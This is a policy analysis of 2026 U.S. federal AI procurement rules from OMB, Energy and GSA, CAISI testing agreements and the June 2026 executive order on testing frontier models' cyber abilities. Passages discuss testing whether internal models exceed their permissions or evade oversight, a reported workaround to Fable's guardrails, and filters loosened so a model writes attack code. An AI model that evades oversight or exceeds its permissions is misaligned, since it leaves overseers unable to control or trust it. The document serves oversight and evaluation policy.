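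OMB advises agencies to limit these extra requests to matters directly relevant to the two principles. An official could easily justify asking how red-teamers looked for political bias, but would find it harder to justify asking whether they had tested the model's ability to assist a cyberattack. Agencies may use the disclosures more broadly when they compare offers, provided the solicitation includes suitable evaluation factors. That would give developers a reason to disclose more than the minimum.

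### Weights, payment and expiry

OMB tells agencies to avoid, where practicable, requiring vendors to disclose "sensitive technical data, such as specific model weights". The instruction comes from the executive order, which also directs OMB to leave vendors room for different approaches. Neither document explains the instruction further, but there are good reasons for it. The weights are among a developer's most valuable assets, and a copy on a government server would give thieves another target. Officials also cannot detect political bias by reading the weights, and questioning the model is far more useful.

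An agency could ask how a developer guards its weights without receiving a copy of them. For example, it could ask how many employees can copy the weights, or whether the company would notice a theft. M-26-04 includes no such question among its minimum or optional items, and it advises agencies to keep requests relevant to the two principles, which makes one harder to add.

OMB says agencies should identify the relevant requirements in the contract as "material to eligibility and payment", which supports termination for default if a vendor refuses to correct a violation. The label also covers the requested documents, so a vendor that refuses to supply a system card could lose the contract even if its model's answers are accurate and neutral. Under the *Escobar* decision, the label helps the government in a False Claims Act case but does not decide the outcome. Under the Federal Register text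 of the order, the vendor must also pay for taking the system out of service if the agency terminates the contract because the vendor failed to comply and did not fix the problem in a reasonable time.

M-26-04 expires on December 11, 2027, unless OMB's director decides otherwise, while M-25-22 has no expiry date. If M-26-04 expires, clauses in existing contracts would normally survive, and the executive order would still stand. But agencies would no longer have to request the four minimum items in new solicitations, and a developer could bargain over documents that it now has to supply.

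The rule lasts two years, which is short given how slowly agencies adopt it. The Pentagon did not issue its guidance until October 20, 2026, seven months after the deadline for updated policies. *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) reports that contracting policy chief John Tenaglia called compliance with the White House directives mandatory but let the military services and defense agencies adapt the model language. The office requesting the AI selects the transparency requirements. MeriTalk's *DOD Sets Contract Requirements for Procuring ‘Unbiased’ AI* describes a provision that gives contractors 15 business days to respond to a written notice about a suspect answer.

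Lyskawa (2026), in *DOD's New AI Procurement Guidance Could Stifle Competition*, warns that the guidance's broad wording could deter smaller companies and that officials could apply it unevenly. Uneven application would also affect what the Pentagon knows, since two commands could buy the same model and hold different documents about it. Civilian practice is diverging as well. According to Will, GSA's own clause has mostly dropped the term "unbiased AI principles".

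### The Energy Department's clause

The Department of Energy issued its letter and clause about eight weeks after OMB's deadline and went further than OMB required in several places. OMB treats system prompts and red-teaming as optional requests for agencies that see a need. Energy's clause gives the department a standing right to ask for both, and it covers all red-teaming, while OMB mentions only red-teaming for bias. OMB suggests that agencies consider asking for updated disclosures when a vendor adds AI features, but Energy requires advance notice of material changes. Energy's clause also requires contractors to check their compliance every year, and it covers other AI systems as well as language models.

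Energy was less demanding elsewhere. It left out OMB's questions about training abroad and about changes made for other governments, which is surprising for a department responsible for nuclear weapons. The executive order directs agencies to charge the vendor for taking a system out of service. Energy's clause does not include that charge, although the department keeps any other legal or contractual remedy.

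The letter also covers only purchases in which AI is a "predominant function", and gives Microsoft Office as an example of a product that may be exempt. M-26-04 has no such threshold. An Energy official who followed the letter could therefore skip a request for information that OMB expects agencies to make.

The exclusion of contracts under which outside organizations run the national laboratories probably limits visibility into frontier developers more than any other exclusion. The Department of Energy says that applying the policy to research is complicated and promises further guidance. For now, the clause does not help the laboratories' scientists obtain a developer's test records, though these scientists are among the people in government best able to understand such records.

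The clause can also affect a developer that sells through other companies. Suppose a consulting firm builds a document search tool for the department, using a model that a frontier developer trained and a cloud company hosts. The firm signs the contract with the department and must put the clause into its subcontract with the cloud company, which must do the same with the developer. The developer may object that it is an ordinary supplier of a standard service and not a subcontractor, and the clause does not define the difference.

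If the developer does accept the clause, it is unclear whose questions it must answer. The wording change that Energy prescribes for subcontracts redirects only the summary of the yearly compliance check. The terms on system prompts and red-teaming still refer to a request by "the Government". The department could argue that it may put these questions directly to the developer, but it would have trouble forcing an answer because it has no contract with the developer and can withhold payment only from the consulting firm.

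The consulting firm may know little about the model. The Department of Energy requires a description of the data only "where reasonably knowable", and notice of changes in training data sources only "to the extent known and disclosable", so the firm can truthfully reply that the developer never told it. On request, the firm must explain its own changes to the model, such as additional training, but this doesn't tell the department about the developer's work. OMB acknowledges in M-26-04 that when an agency buys through a third party, what the agency can learn depends on the developer's willingness to cooperate.

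### What a system card already covers

Much of what agencies must request is already in documents that developers write for all their customers. According to M-26-04, a model, system or data card often summarizes the training process, describes risks and mitigations, and gives scores on standard benchmarks. The table compares a published system card that has those usual contents with OMB's list.

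| Item in M-26-04 | Status | Does the card supply it? |
|---|---|---|
| Model, system or data card | Minimum | Yes |
| Acceptable use policy | Minimum | No, but developers typically write one anyway |
| Resources for users | Minimum | No, but ordinary tutorials and guides suffice |
| Way to report bad answers | Minimum | No, but an inbox suffices |
| Training steps that affect factual accuracy | Optional | Partly, in the training summary |
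| System prompts | Optional | Not usually |
| Outputs that filters block | Optional | Partly, under measures against risks |
| Red-teaming for bias | Optional | Only if the developer chose to report it |
| Bias evaluations and their methods | Optional | Scores perhaps, methods less often |
| Training abroad and changes for other governments | Optional | Not usually |
| Changes by a reseller or integrator | Optional | No, because another company makes them |

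A developer that publishes such a card, a use policy and some user guides, and has a support inbox, meets the minimum requirements without writing any new documents. The rules guarantee that the contracting office will receive these documents, but officials could already have read most of them. Officials would learn more from the optional items, especially the system prompts and the methods behind the bias tests.

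Of the five kinds of information a government might want, the card covers only capabilities in any depth. It describes a finished model, and if it comes out on release day, no one can act on it beforehand. It usually omits the models a company runs only for its own staff, the protection of the weights, the next training run and incidents. The reporting channel that OMB requires carries information from government users to the vendor, not from the vendor to the government.

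The request may still affect a developer's liability for false statements in its card. A company that publishes a false test result on its own initiative has not necessarily made a false statement to the government. If it submits the same card under a contract that makes documentation material to payment, knowing that the result is false, government lawyers could try to bring a False Claims Act case. That risk should make developers more careful about what they put in their cards, but it may also make them write less. OMB describes a card as outlining "all essential information" but sets no minimum contents, so a developer worried about liability could leave out its results on dangerous abilities and probably still satisfy the request.

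## How did the GSA's AI clause change before it took effect?

OMB left each agency to write its own contract language. GSA's language matters more than most because other agencies can buy frontier models through its catalog. In 2026 GSA wrote three versions of a standard AI clause, 552.239-7001. The March draft covered every kind of AI and banned foreign components. The June draft covered only large language models (LLMs) but imposed duties on every type of company in the supply chain, including the developer. The final version, issued on September 28 and effective October 19, makes a subcontractor's duties depend on whether it handles Government Data.

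The clause defines Government Data as, roughly, what the government submits to a model and what the model produces in response. Most of the clause protects this data from the companies. For example, contractors may not train models on it unless the contract expressly allows them to. A smaller group of terms gives the government information about the model.

### Three versions in seven months

GSA released the first draft on March 6 and planned to add it to the catalog's next "refresh", a periodic update of the standard terms. Contractors had two weeks to comment. One day before the deadline, GSA extended it to April 3 and removed the clause from that refresh, according to Wiley's *GSA Delays Rollout of AI Procurement Terms and Conditions* (2026).

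The draft, GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), applied to any contract for "Artificial Intelligence capabilities", a term GSA did not define. Within 30 days of award, the contractor had to disclose every AI system it used to perform the contract. On request, it also had to supply documents on the system's decision logic, known biases and limits, and anything else the agency needed to monitor its performance and risks. An agency could have read that last item broadly, but the duty to supply documents covered only "existing commercial documentation", so a developer would not have had to run new tests or write new reports.

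The March draft would also have required contractors to make a reasonable effort to offer an old model and its replacement side by side, for 30 days with a major new version and 15 days with a minor one. Agencies could have used that time to give both models the same questions and compare the answers. Neither Will nor MeriTalk mentions such a period in the final clause.

The draft gave the government a license to use the AI for "any lawful Government purpose". Its most disputed term said the system "must not refuse to produce data outputs or conduct analyses" because of a company's discretionary policies. Developers did not have to retrain the model or alter its weights, so the term mainly affected usage rules and filters added to the model. The law firm Baker Botts concluded that the draft overrode vendors' safety policies, and Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming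 MAS Refresh* linked it to the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over similar wording. Yet the draft also required contractors to report weakened safeguards. GSA dropped the ban on refusals in June, as Mondaq's *GSA Seeks Comment On Updated AI Contract Clause* (2026) reports.

GSA published the June draft in the Federal Register on June 17 under the title *General Services Acquisition Regulation; Acquisition of Information and Communication Technology* (2026), with comments due by August 3. The draft defined four roles: the developer of an LLM, the operator of the system, the integrator that builds the model into a product, and the service provider. *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors* (Letson, Fuentes and Delmare, 2026) explains that each role had its own flow-down clause.

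Of the three versions, the June draft applied most directly to frontier developers. A company that trained a model would have had written duties even if another company sold and operated it. The main contractor would have had to get each of the four kinds of company to attest that it had met the requirements. PolicyRisk's *GSA Seeks Input on AI Data Protection Regulations* (2026) adds that the contractor would have had to name every LLM and the companies in the four roles within 120 days of starting work, unless the contract set another date. Those lists would have shown GSA which developers' models were used in the software that agencies buy.

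After receiving more than 75 comments, GSA issued the final clause as a class deviation. The clause applies only if the government is buying a system in which an LLM is a "material feature" and Government Data goes directly into the LLM or comes out of it. Otherwise the clause is "self-deleting", meaning it has no effect even if a contracting officer has put it in the contract. GSA also removed the definitions of the four roles, but the final clause still refers to them, according to a comparison of the June and final texts on Mondaq (2026). GSA had not said whether it would issue new flow-down clauses for each role.

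Starting October 19, new solicitations must contain the clause. *GSA Acquisition Regulation (GSAR) Class Deviations in Response to Executive Order 14275* (Koses, 2026) lets contracting officers add new terms to older contracts "with appropriate consideration", meaning the contractor receives something of value in return. GSA planned to update its catalog contracts in bulk through a refresh scheduled for November 6, according to Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026).

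The March column of the table follows GSA's own draft. The June column relies on law-firm summaries and PolicyRisk, a commercial tracking service that is a weaker source. The last column lists the main terms from the combined accounts of Will, MeriTalk, Mondaq, Wiley and Legal 500.

| Subject | March draft | June draft | Final clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | All "AI capabilities" | LLMs that process Government Data, except in common commercial products or incidental uses | Purchases in which an LLM is a material feature and directly receives or produces Government Data |
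| Disclosure of AI systems used | Every system used in the work, within 30 days of award | Every LLM and the companies in four roles, within 120 days of starting work by default | Includes changes to the LLM made for foreign governments |
| Documentation | Existing documents on request, including system cards, test methods and known biases | System cards, decision logic and similar documents on request, with an exception for trade secrets | Includes subcontractor attestations, proof of due diligence, and guidance where compliance depends on configuration |
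| Notice of model changes | Within 7 days if a change weakens safeguards or outputs; 30 days before some other changes | Revised rules with a definition of "material change" | Within 7 days if a material change weakens safeguards or outputs |
| Incident notice | 72 hours, for confirmed or suspected incidents | 72 hours, for any incident affecting a company that handles Government Data | 72 hours, if an incident affects the contract's LLM and may affect Government Data |
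| Government testing | Automated assessments at any time | Automated assessments at any time | Automated assessments; the government may suspend use at any time |
| Foreign components | Banned | Preference for U.S. companies; ban on components under adversary governments' control | Preference for U.S. systems; some relief for open models |
| Flow-down | None required, but the contractor answers for its providers | Four clauses, one for each role | Subcontractors that do specified AI work and handle Government Data |
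| Permitted uses | Any lawful government purpose; no refusals based on company policy | Broad license cut back and ban on refusals removed | Clause overrides conflicting commercial terms; no training on Government Data unless authorized |

### What an agency learns under the final clause

The seven-day notice is the closest thing in the clause to a safety report. According to Will, the contractor must tell the government about any "material change that materially increases" the bias of outputs, weakens safety guardrails or behavioral constraints, or reduces truthfulness or performance. The contractor judges whether both the change and its effect are material, so a company that wants to avoid sending notices could decide that either one is not.

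In the March draft, the contractor's seven days to give notice began when it identified the change. If GSA kept that starting point, an agency could hear about a weaker safeguard a week after its staff began using the new version. It might never hear about a safeguard that the developer weakened by accident and did not test. The March draft also required the notice to describe the change, its purpose, how the contractor evaluated it, and any new limitations or trade-offs. From those details, an agency would learn something about how the developer tests its safeguards.

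The notice trigger covers only changes for the worse. If an update left every filter in place but made the model much better at finding flaws in other people's software, cybersecurity officials would want to know at once, but the developer could reasonably say that no notice was required.

The contractor has 72 hours to report two other kinds of event to the contracting officer. One is a material violation of the clause, and MeriTalk reports that the 72 hours start when the company gains "actual knowledge" of it. For example, the company must report it if an engineer discovers that the company has used an agency's documents to train a model without authorization. A company without good internal checks may never gain actual knowledge of a violation, which makes the requirement less useful. The requirement also doesn't cover dangerous conduct that the clause allows.

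The other is a security incident that affects an LLM used in the contract and may affect the confidentiality, integrity or availability of Government Data. The contractor must send daily updates until it resolves the incident. If the system has FedRAMP approval, the contractor can use a report it has already prepared under federal cybersecurity rules, provided the report contains substantially the same information and the contracting officer gets it at the same time. An intrusion at the developer's laboratory that could not affect Government Data would not trigger this notice. June's broader wording might have covered an incident at a supplier even when Government Data was not at risk.

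Agencies must also receive a summary of any intermediate steps a system takes before it answers, such as reasoning, retrieving documents or acting as an agent. Staff can see the summary on screen if the product has a user interface, and administrators can obtain it through a software connection with an audit trail. If an AI agent searched a personnel database, opened three files and drafted a letter, the summary could show that it opened a file it didn't need.

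The contractor has to summarize only the steps that the system records, and does not have to explain the model's internal reasoning. The summary will therefore contain little if the system records few steps. The March draft was more specific, requiring the summary to show which model handled each request and why, and to link to the sources the system had used. That would have let an agency see when a service sent its questions to a cheaper model, which the answers alone might not reveal.

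Contractors must also disclose whether a covered LLM has changes made at a foreign government's request or to meet its requirements. They must first make reasonable inquiries, which matters when the seller did not develop the model. They presumably disclose this to the contracting officer, as in the March text. The disclosure could reveal that a model avoids certain political subjects because its developer also sells it abroad. It would not reveal a separate version sold only abroad, since the agency is not buying that version.

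GSA narrowed this duty over the year. The March draft covered changes made for any "non-U.S. federal government or commercial compliance or regulatory framework", which arguably included U.S. state laws and private standards. The final duty, as MeriTalk describes it, covers only changes made to meet foreign governments' requirements, so a developer that altered its model to comply with California law would no longer have to disclose the change.

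All of these terms depend on what the contractor knows and chooses to classify as reportable. The assessment term instead lets the agency run its own automated tests of the LLM, without waiting for a triggering event, and get the results directly. It may test for bias, truthfulness, safety, "unsolicited ideological content" and other factors of its choice. Under the March draft, the agency could keep the results secret from the contractor, and could also keep the questions secret, making it harder for a developer to prepare for the tests.

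The March draft limited these tests to the system "as deployed and configured for government users". Such tests show how the model behaves with the agency's filters in place, but not what it could do without them. They also provide no information about models the agency has not bought.

The government can now suspend use of the LLM at any time. The June draft allowed suspension only until the contractor had dealt with performance problems. An agency no longer has to cite a performance problem first, which gives it more leverage when a contractor is slow to answer questions.

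Neither Will nor MeriTalk describes a duty for the agency to share what it learns with CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing office. A contracting officer in one department could receive notice of a weakened safeguard while another department kept using the same model without knowing about it.

### Which objections changed the text

GSA wrote the first draft to carry out OMB's April 2025 memorandum, which told agencies to protect their data and collect enough documents to judge an AI system's risks. The draft also contained the neutrality principles from the presidential order on "woke AI". Industry groups mostly accepted the aim of protecting data but objected to the range of products the draft covered, the companies it bound and how much those companies would have to reveal.

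Contractors had reason to worry that documents on testing and decision logic would expose trade secrets, but agencies wanted those documents for their impact assessments. As a compromise, the March draft let officials see confidential material but barred its release unless the law required it. In June GSA added an exception for trade secrets, as Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) notes. The exception may let a developer withhold documents that the agency could have read under a confidentiality rule alone. A developer's methods of testing for dangerous abilities could qualify as trade secrets, and they are among the things an overseer would most want to know.

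Companies made less progress on their standard commercial terms. Software firms usually sell to everyone under the same agreement, and federal rules on commercial buying encourage agencies to accept customary terms. GSA had good reason to make its clause override those agreements, because a developer's standard terms could otherwise let it use customer data in ways the clause forbids. Baker Botts gives the example of a 200-person company that sells a document analysis tool to the Department of Veterans Affairs. Under the March draft, that company would have been responsible for its AI provider's compliance, even though it bought access under a click-through agreement it could not negotiate. According to the Mondaq comparison, the final clause still overrides all of a contractor's commercial agreements.

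The cost of compliance was another complaint. PSC (2026), a trade association of government contractors, asked GSA to lighten the burden and phase the clause in. A company has to set up logging, separate the government's data and prepare for 72-hour reports whether it sells the government $50,000 or $50 million worth of AI. Federal sales can be small, as the Pentagon's visible commitments show, so a developer with mostly private customers could decide they are not worth the trouble. The government would answer that a leaked file does the same harm regardless of how little the agency paid for the service.

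GSA made some concessions on cost. It let contractors reuse existing security reports and excluded AI that they use only in their own offices. It also capped a contractor's payment toward taking a system out of service at 25 percent of the affected order, a percentage the June draft had left for the contracting officer to fill in. New contracts got only a short transition, because the clause took effect three weeks after it appeared.

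The ban on foreign components drew heavy criticism because AI products often contain open-source parts written in many countries. In June, GSA replaced the ban with a preference for American systems. PSC welcomed the change, but BSA, a software industry group, wanted GSA to also remove the remaining restrictions on foreign open-source components. *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) listed the possible exclusion of open-source AI among the main concerns of Palantir, Microsoft, Nvidia and other companies.

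GSA granted part of this request in the final clause. Contractors do not have to pass the foreign-control terms down for open-source components, or for "fully open" models, whose code, weights and training data are all public. The exception does not cover open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights but keep the training code and data private. The distinction makes sense for a buyer, because outsiders can inspect all of a fully open model but can learn little about how a model was trained from its weights alone. PSC had called the flow-down duties unworkable for developers of open-weight models. A developer that publishes its weights may not know that a contractor is using them.

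Trade groups and companies disagreed about who should bear the duties. BSA asked GSA to limit the clause to LLM developers because most service providers could not comply with it. Nvidia argued that the duties should fall on whoever handles the data, regardless of who created the model. GSA largely adopted Nvidia's approach. BSA's proposal would have put the duties on the companies that know most about the models and would probably have given the government more information about frontier developers.

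Industry largely got what it wanted on political neutrality. The June draft required a "neutral, nonpartisan tool" and barred contractors from introducing partisan bias through training data or system prompts, so an agency checking compliance would have had reason to ask about both. The final clause instead calls for "reasonable efforts" to make answers accurate and objective, which gives officials less reason to ask how the developer trained the model. OMB's December 2025 memorandum still requires agencies to request its four basic items.

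### The same change in two models

Suppose an agency buys a chat assistant directly from a frontier developer under a GSA contract with the final clause. Employees paste documents into it, so Government Data goes into the model. Security professionals have complained that the assistant refuses harmless requests to examine code. On March 1 the developer releases an update with a looser filter. The developer's tests show that the assistant now also answers some requests for working attack code that the previous version refused.

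The developer must decide whether this is a material change that materially weakens a guardrail. If it decides yes and counts from the release date, it must notify the government by March 8. By then, staff will have used the weaker version for a week. The agency can ask questions, run its own tests or suspend the assistant. A suspension affects only the agency's use, and the developer can keep offering the update to everyone else.

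If the developer decides that the effect is too small to report, the agency will have to discover the change itself. It can use an automated test, but only if it put similar requests to the old version and kept the answers. Otherwise the agency will see that the assistant answers some dangerous requests, but won't know that the assistant used to refuse them. If the developer's lawyers later conclude that it should have given notice, the missed notice may be a material violation, which the developer would have 72 hours to report.

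The result could be different if the agency had bought the assistant from an integrator that built it on the developer's model. The integrator must notify the agency of the change but, as Legal 500 observes, may depend on the developer to learn of it. If the developer runs the model on its own servers, it handles the agency's documents, so the integrator must pass the clause down to it. If a cloud company runs the model, the developer may never handle those documents, and only its commercial contracts would oblige it to tell anyone about the filter. The June draft's flow-down clause for developers applied regardless of who ran the model.

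In April the developer loosens the same filter in a more capable model that only its own researchers use. The researchers let this model run programs and change code on the company's systems, so a failure could do more damage than one in the agency's assistant. The clause does not apply, because the government is not buying this model and no Government Data goes into it, so the developer does not have to send a notice and the agency has no right to test the model.

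The clause excludes a contractor's internal systems unless the contracting officer specifies otherwise, so the officer could extend it to an internal model that the developer uses to prepare work for the agency. Extending it to a research model that has nothing to do with the contract would be much harder to justify.

In September the developer turns the research model into the next version of the assistant, and the agency starts using it. Its filter is as loose as the one the agency has had since March, so the developer can argue that the new version weakens no safeguard and requires no notice. But the new model writes better attack code, and the filter lets that code through.

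## Can a sale give the government access to test a model?

The GSA clause lets an agency run automated tests, using the same settings as its own staff, on a language model it has bought. By then the developer has usually released the model, and its researchers may already be working with a stronger one. To test a model earlier, or to test one the developer doesn't sell, the government needs access that an ordinary sale doesn't include.

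| Test | Access the testers need | What they can find | What they will probably miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A buyer's test of the product it will use | An account or software connection, and the agency's own questions | Errors, bias and weak filters in the agency's own work | Abilities that the filters hide, and any model the agency has not bought |
| A government test before public release | The unreleased model, preferably also without its safeguards, and secure computers to test it on | Dangerous abilities, while the developer can still add safeguards or delay the release | Uses that only appear once the public has the model, and the effects of later updates |
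| A test of a model kept inside the company | Repeated access to the model with the tools and permissions that employees give it, and records of what it has done | Whether it exceeds its permissions or evades oversight in the company's own systems | Behavior in situations the testers did not think to create |

### What the extra access is for

Agencies can cheaply test leading models before deciding what to buy, because GSA runs a platform called USAi where federal employees can try them. The developer's filters stay in place during these tests, so if a model refuses to write attack code, the agency doesn't learn whether it is able to.

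To measure the ability itself, testers need a version with weaker filters or none. Anthropic sold its strongest model, Mythos, to a limited group and offered the public a version called Fable with extra guardrails. In a dispute in June 2026, the government said a trusted partner had found a way around those guardrails that gave Fable the abilities of Mythos. Gold (2026), in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*, identified the partner as Amazon. Anthropic replied that the workarounds were "simple" and that other public models had similar ones. If the government was right, a test of Fable with its guardrails working would have badly understated what a determined user could get from it.

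Internal models are harder to test. A model that writes code on the company's own systems has permissions that no customer's copy has, so testers would have to examine it on those systems or in a close imitation of them. They would also have to test it repeatedly, because the company keeps training and changing it. The risk of theft is a reason to test it on the company's premises.

None of these tests gives a guarantee. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the risk of losing control of AI, said in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very hard to know whether results hold outside the test settings. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford University, added that results become less reliable as testers move from a single model to systems of several agents. The internal models an overseer would most like to understand are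 often used in such systems.

### CAISI's agreements

CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing office, does the second kind of test. It made its first agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI*. On May 5, 2026, the office added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and said it had renegotiated the older ones to fit the current administration's priorities.

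*CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, an announcement from NIST, the standards institute that houses CAISI, reports more than 40 completed evaluations, including some of unreleased advanced models. Developers often provide versions with reduced or no safeguards. Experts from other agencies can take part, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings. NIST doesn't say how many of the evaluations took place before a model's release or whether any changed a developer's plans.

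Some of this testing may overlap with the third kind, since a company may already be using an unreleased model internally. But NIST describes tests of what models can do and does not mention testers reviewing the permissions a company gives its internal models or the logs of their work.

There is no public sign that any of this access depends on a purchase. NIST's announcement mentions no purchase contract, and the first two agreements came almost a year before the Pentagon's awards to the same companies. Anthropic's case is better evidence. Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* recounts that the Defense Department designated Anthropic a supply chain risk shortly before Anthropic released a preview of Mythos in April 2026. In May, CAISI still counted its agreement with Anthropic among those it was building on, so the testing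 relationship apparently survived the collapse of the buying relationship.

There could still be an informal connection. All five companies have sold AI to federal agencies, directly or through others, and a supplier has reason to oblige a large customer. In *US relationship with frontier AI developers takes the spotlight*, Whitford (2026) described federal contracts as the administration's means of influence in May and wrote that it was expanding the voluntary assessments alongside them.

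CAISI has one formal link to procurement, a memorandum of understanding with GSA from March 2026. According to NIST's *CAISI signs MOU with GSA to boost AI evaluation science* (2026), CAISI will help GSA and other agencies work out how to measure the performance and security of models on USAi. The planned products include guidelines for "pre-deployment assessments". Here the phrase means testing before an agency starts to use a model, which can be long after release, whereas in CAISI's agreements with developers it means testing before public release. The memorandum should improve buyers' tests and could ease the shortage of skilled testers that GAO found. However, it is between two government offices, and NIST's account of it mentions no duty for developers to provide access.

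Tillipman cites a Wall Street Journal report that, about a week after the June 2026 executive order, administration officials told CAISI to stop reporting publicly on its assessments while they put the order into effect. Testing continued internally, but the office had still not resumed publishing by November 8, according to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026), and members of Congress had been asking why since August.

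The halt makes CAISI's knowledge less useful to a contracting officer, who can't look up a published result and may not know whom to ask for an unpublished one, but it doesn't reduce what CAISI knows.

The office, which the administration has renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), is also small. It receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget, and has no permanent director. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the office's staff to report informally to a White House office. A contract that promised the government more access would not by itself give CAISSI the staff to use that access.

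### The order of June 2026

President Trump set up a second testing channel on June 2, 2026, with Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. In May, he had abandoned a draft that would have given the government 90 days to review a model. Tom's Hardware reports that an even earlier draft would have made the review mandatory.

Section 3 of the signed order gave several departments 60 days, until August 1, to develop a classified process for testing how well a model can carry out advanced cyber operations. The process also sets the threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models cross it, after consulting White House and cybersecurity officials.

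The departments also had to work with AI developers to design a voluntary framework. A developer can use it to ask whether a model still under development meets the definition. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", the organizations that get a powerful model early to find and fix weaknesses in their own systems. The developer and the government choose those partners together. Government testers must respect conditions on confidentiality, security and intellectual property.

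The 30-day access period is a maximum, so a company that offers access for three days still takes part. The period ends when the model goes to trusted partners, which may be weeks before the public gets it. This lets the government see the model before anyone else outside the company uses it. But a developer can run a model internally for months before it plans any release, and the order sets no deadline for telling the government about it.

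The benchmark covers only cyber abilities, so being able to help someone make a biological weapon would not make a model a covered model. CAISI's agreements extend to national security capabilities and risks in general.

The order states that nothing in Section 3 authorizes a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement for developing or releasing AI models. This disclaimer doesn't mention purchasing. An agency that buys only models the government has tested could say that it is choosing a supplier and that the developer remains free to release any model. Under another provision, the order creates no enforceable rights against the government, so a developer that disagrees with a designation has no remedy under the order itself.

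The order also does not require the developer's consent for a designation. In practice, though, the NSA would struggle to measure an unreleased model that the company did not share. After release, officials could test the model as any customer can, but only with its filters on and too late to affect the launch.

### A finished framework that the public cannot read

According to the White House, the departments met the deadline. An official said the framework was complete and talks on next steps had begun (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*). But *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported on August 3 that the White House would not disclose the framework's contents, who had seen it or when companies would start using it.

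The framework was still unpublished on September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Outsiders therefore can't check whether it adds anything to the order, such as a minimum period of access, a requirement to remove safeguards or a link to federal contracts. By that date Sam Altman had said that OpenAI submitted its Astra model, so at least one developer appears to have used the process. The government doesn't have to publish the results or name the companies that take part.

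### Export controls did more

On June 12, ten days after signing an order that disclaimed any power to license models, the administration used a different law to place Fable 5 and Mythos 5 under export controls. The controls barred Anthropic from letting foreign nationals use the models, including its own foreign employees, so Anthropic disabled both for all customers. The government let selected American organizations use Mythos again at the end of the month and lifted the controls on June 30. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that his department had worked with the company for two weeks to "analyze and approve Fable 5".

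According to Lutnick's letter, which The Indian Express' *Anthropic set to restore Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) relays from Reuters, Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks in the models, tell the government about any malicious activity and work with it on protocols, standards and releases for Mythos, Fable "and future models". No known purchase agreement covers future models as directly, although the letter's wording, "work diligently", leaves much room for argument about what the company must hand over.

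The government's power as a buyer can't explain this result, because it had already tried to stop buying from Anthropic. The company stood to lose its other customers. OpenAI had much better relations with the government, yet it limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of vetted partners after a request from the White House. CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* quotes Altman as saying he didn't like "the government picking the customers", though he thought extensive safety testing was not a bad idea.

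### Tillipman's three routes to a requirement

Tillipman argues that the government can make its voluntary tests practically compulsory by buying AI. The major developers already sell to agencies and want to sell more, and an agency doesn't need licensing power to prefer a supplier whose models have gone through those tests. She describes three ways this preference could become a requirement.

Congress could pass a statute requiring developers that sell models to the government to let it test them. One precedent is Section 508 of the Rehabilitation Act, which requires federal agencies to buy information technology that people with disabilities can use. The law did not regulate sales to anyone else, but vendors had to document that their products met the standard, and other large buyers began to ask for the same documents. Companies found it cheaper to build accessibility into every product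 than to keep a separate federal version.

The president could also act without Congress, through an executive order that leads to contract clauses, as happened with the rules on "woke AI." The Pentagon's cybersecurity certification for contractors also grew out of an executive order.

The least visible route requires no general rule. An agency could give a company a better score for taking part in the testing. A contracting officer could consider participation when judging whether a company is fit to perform the contract. Or a main contractor could protect itself by requiring participation from the developer whose model it resells.

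Tillipman expects participation to become a credential because most agencies can't judge a model's cyber abilities themselves, and no official wants to have chosen a model that later causes a disaster. If the developer can point to a government test, the official can more easily defend the choice. The credential would be having gone through the process, because the designation itself is more a warning than an endorsement.

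### Which steps have happened

The chain from voluntary test to condition of sale has several links. Only the early ones are in place.

| Step | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Developers let the government test unreleased models | Happened, under CAISI's agreements since 2024 |
| The government creates a threshold for covered models | Happened, according to the White House, but the threshold is secret |
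| A developer submits a model under the new framework | Happened at least once, according to Altman |
| The testing office works with the buying office | Partly; the CAISI–GSA memorandum concerns methods for agencies' own tests |
| Agencies prefer sellers that take part | A prediction, with no public example |
| A standard clause requires participation | Has not happened in the known OMB, Energy or GSA terms |
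| Congress makes participation a condition of sale | Has not happened |

GSA's final AI clause is mild evidence against a quick move to the later steps. GSA issued it on September 28, eight weeks after the framework was complete, and could easily have made participation a condition. None of the published descriptions of the clause mentions such a condition. GSA may have had practical reasons for leaving it out, since it was cutting back the clause's demands at the time.

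The Section 508 comparison supports Tillipman on one important point, which is that a modest federal market could affect a much larger private one. A developer normally trains one flagship model for all its customers, and it would make no sense to train a separate one for the government. If agencies would buy only models that had been tested before release, the developer would have to submit the model it sells to everyone.

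The comparison with Section 508 is weaker in other respects. Section 508 came with a statute and public standards, and private buyers could read and use vendors' documents, but a hospital or bank can't do the same with a classified finding. Accessibility is also a feature of the product, so a buyer can check it on delivery, but an agency that first considers a model after its launch can no longer get access before release. It would need a contract already in force that covered the developer's next model. The Pentagon's agreements could contain such a term, since the department wants new models within 30 days of release, but none has been published.

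### What could break the chain

An agency might want the model too much to exclude its developer for refusing a test. The developer may also prefer to lose federal orders than risk delaying a major release by a month.

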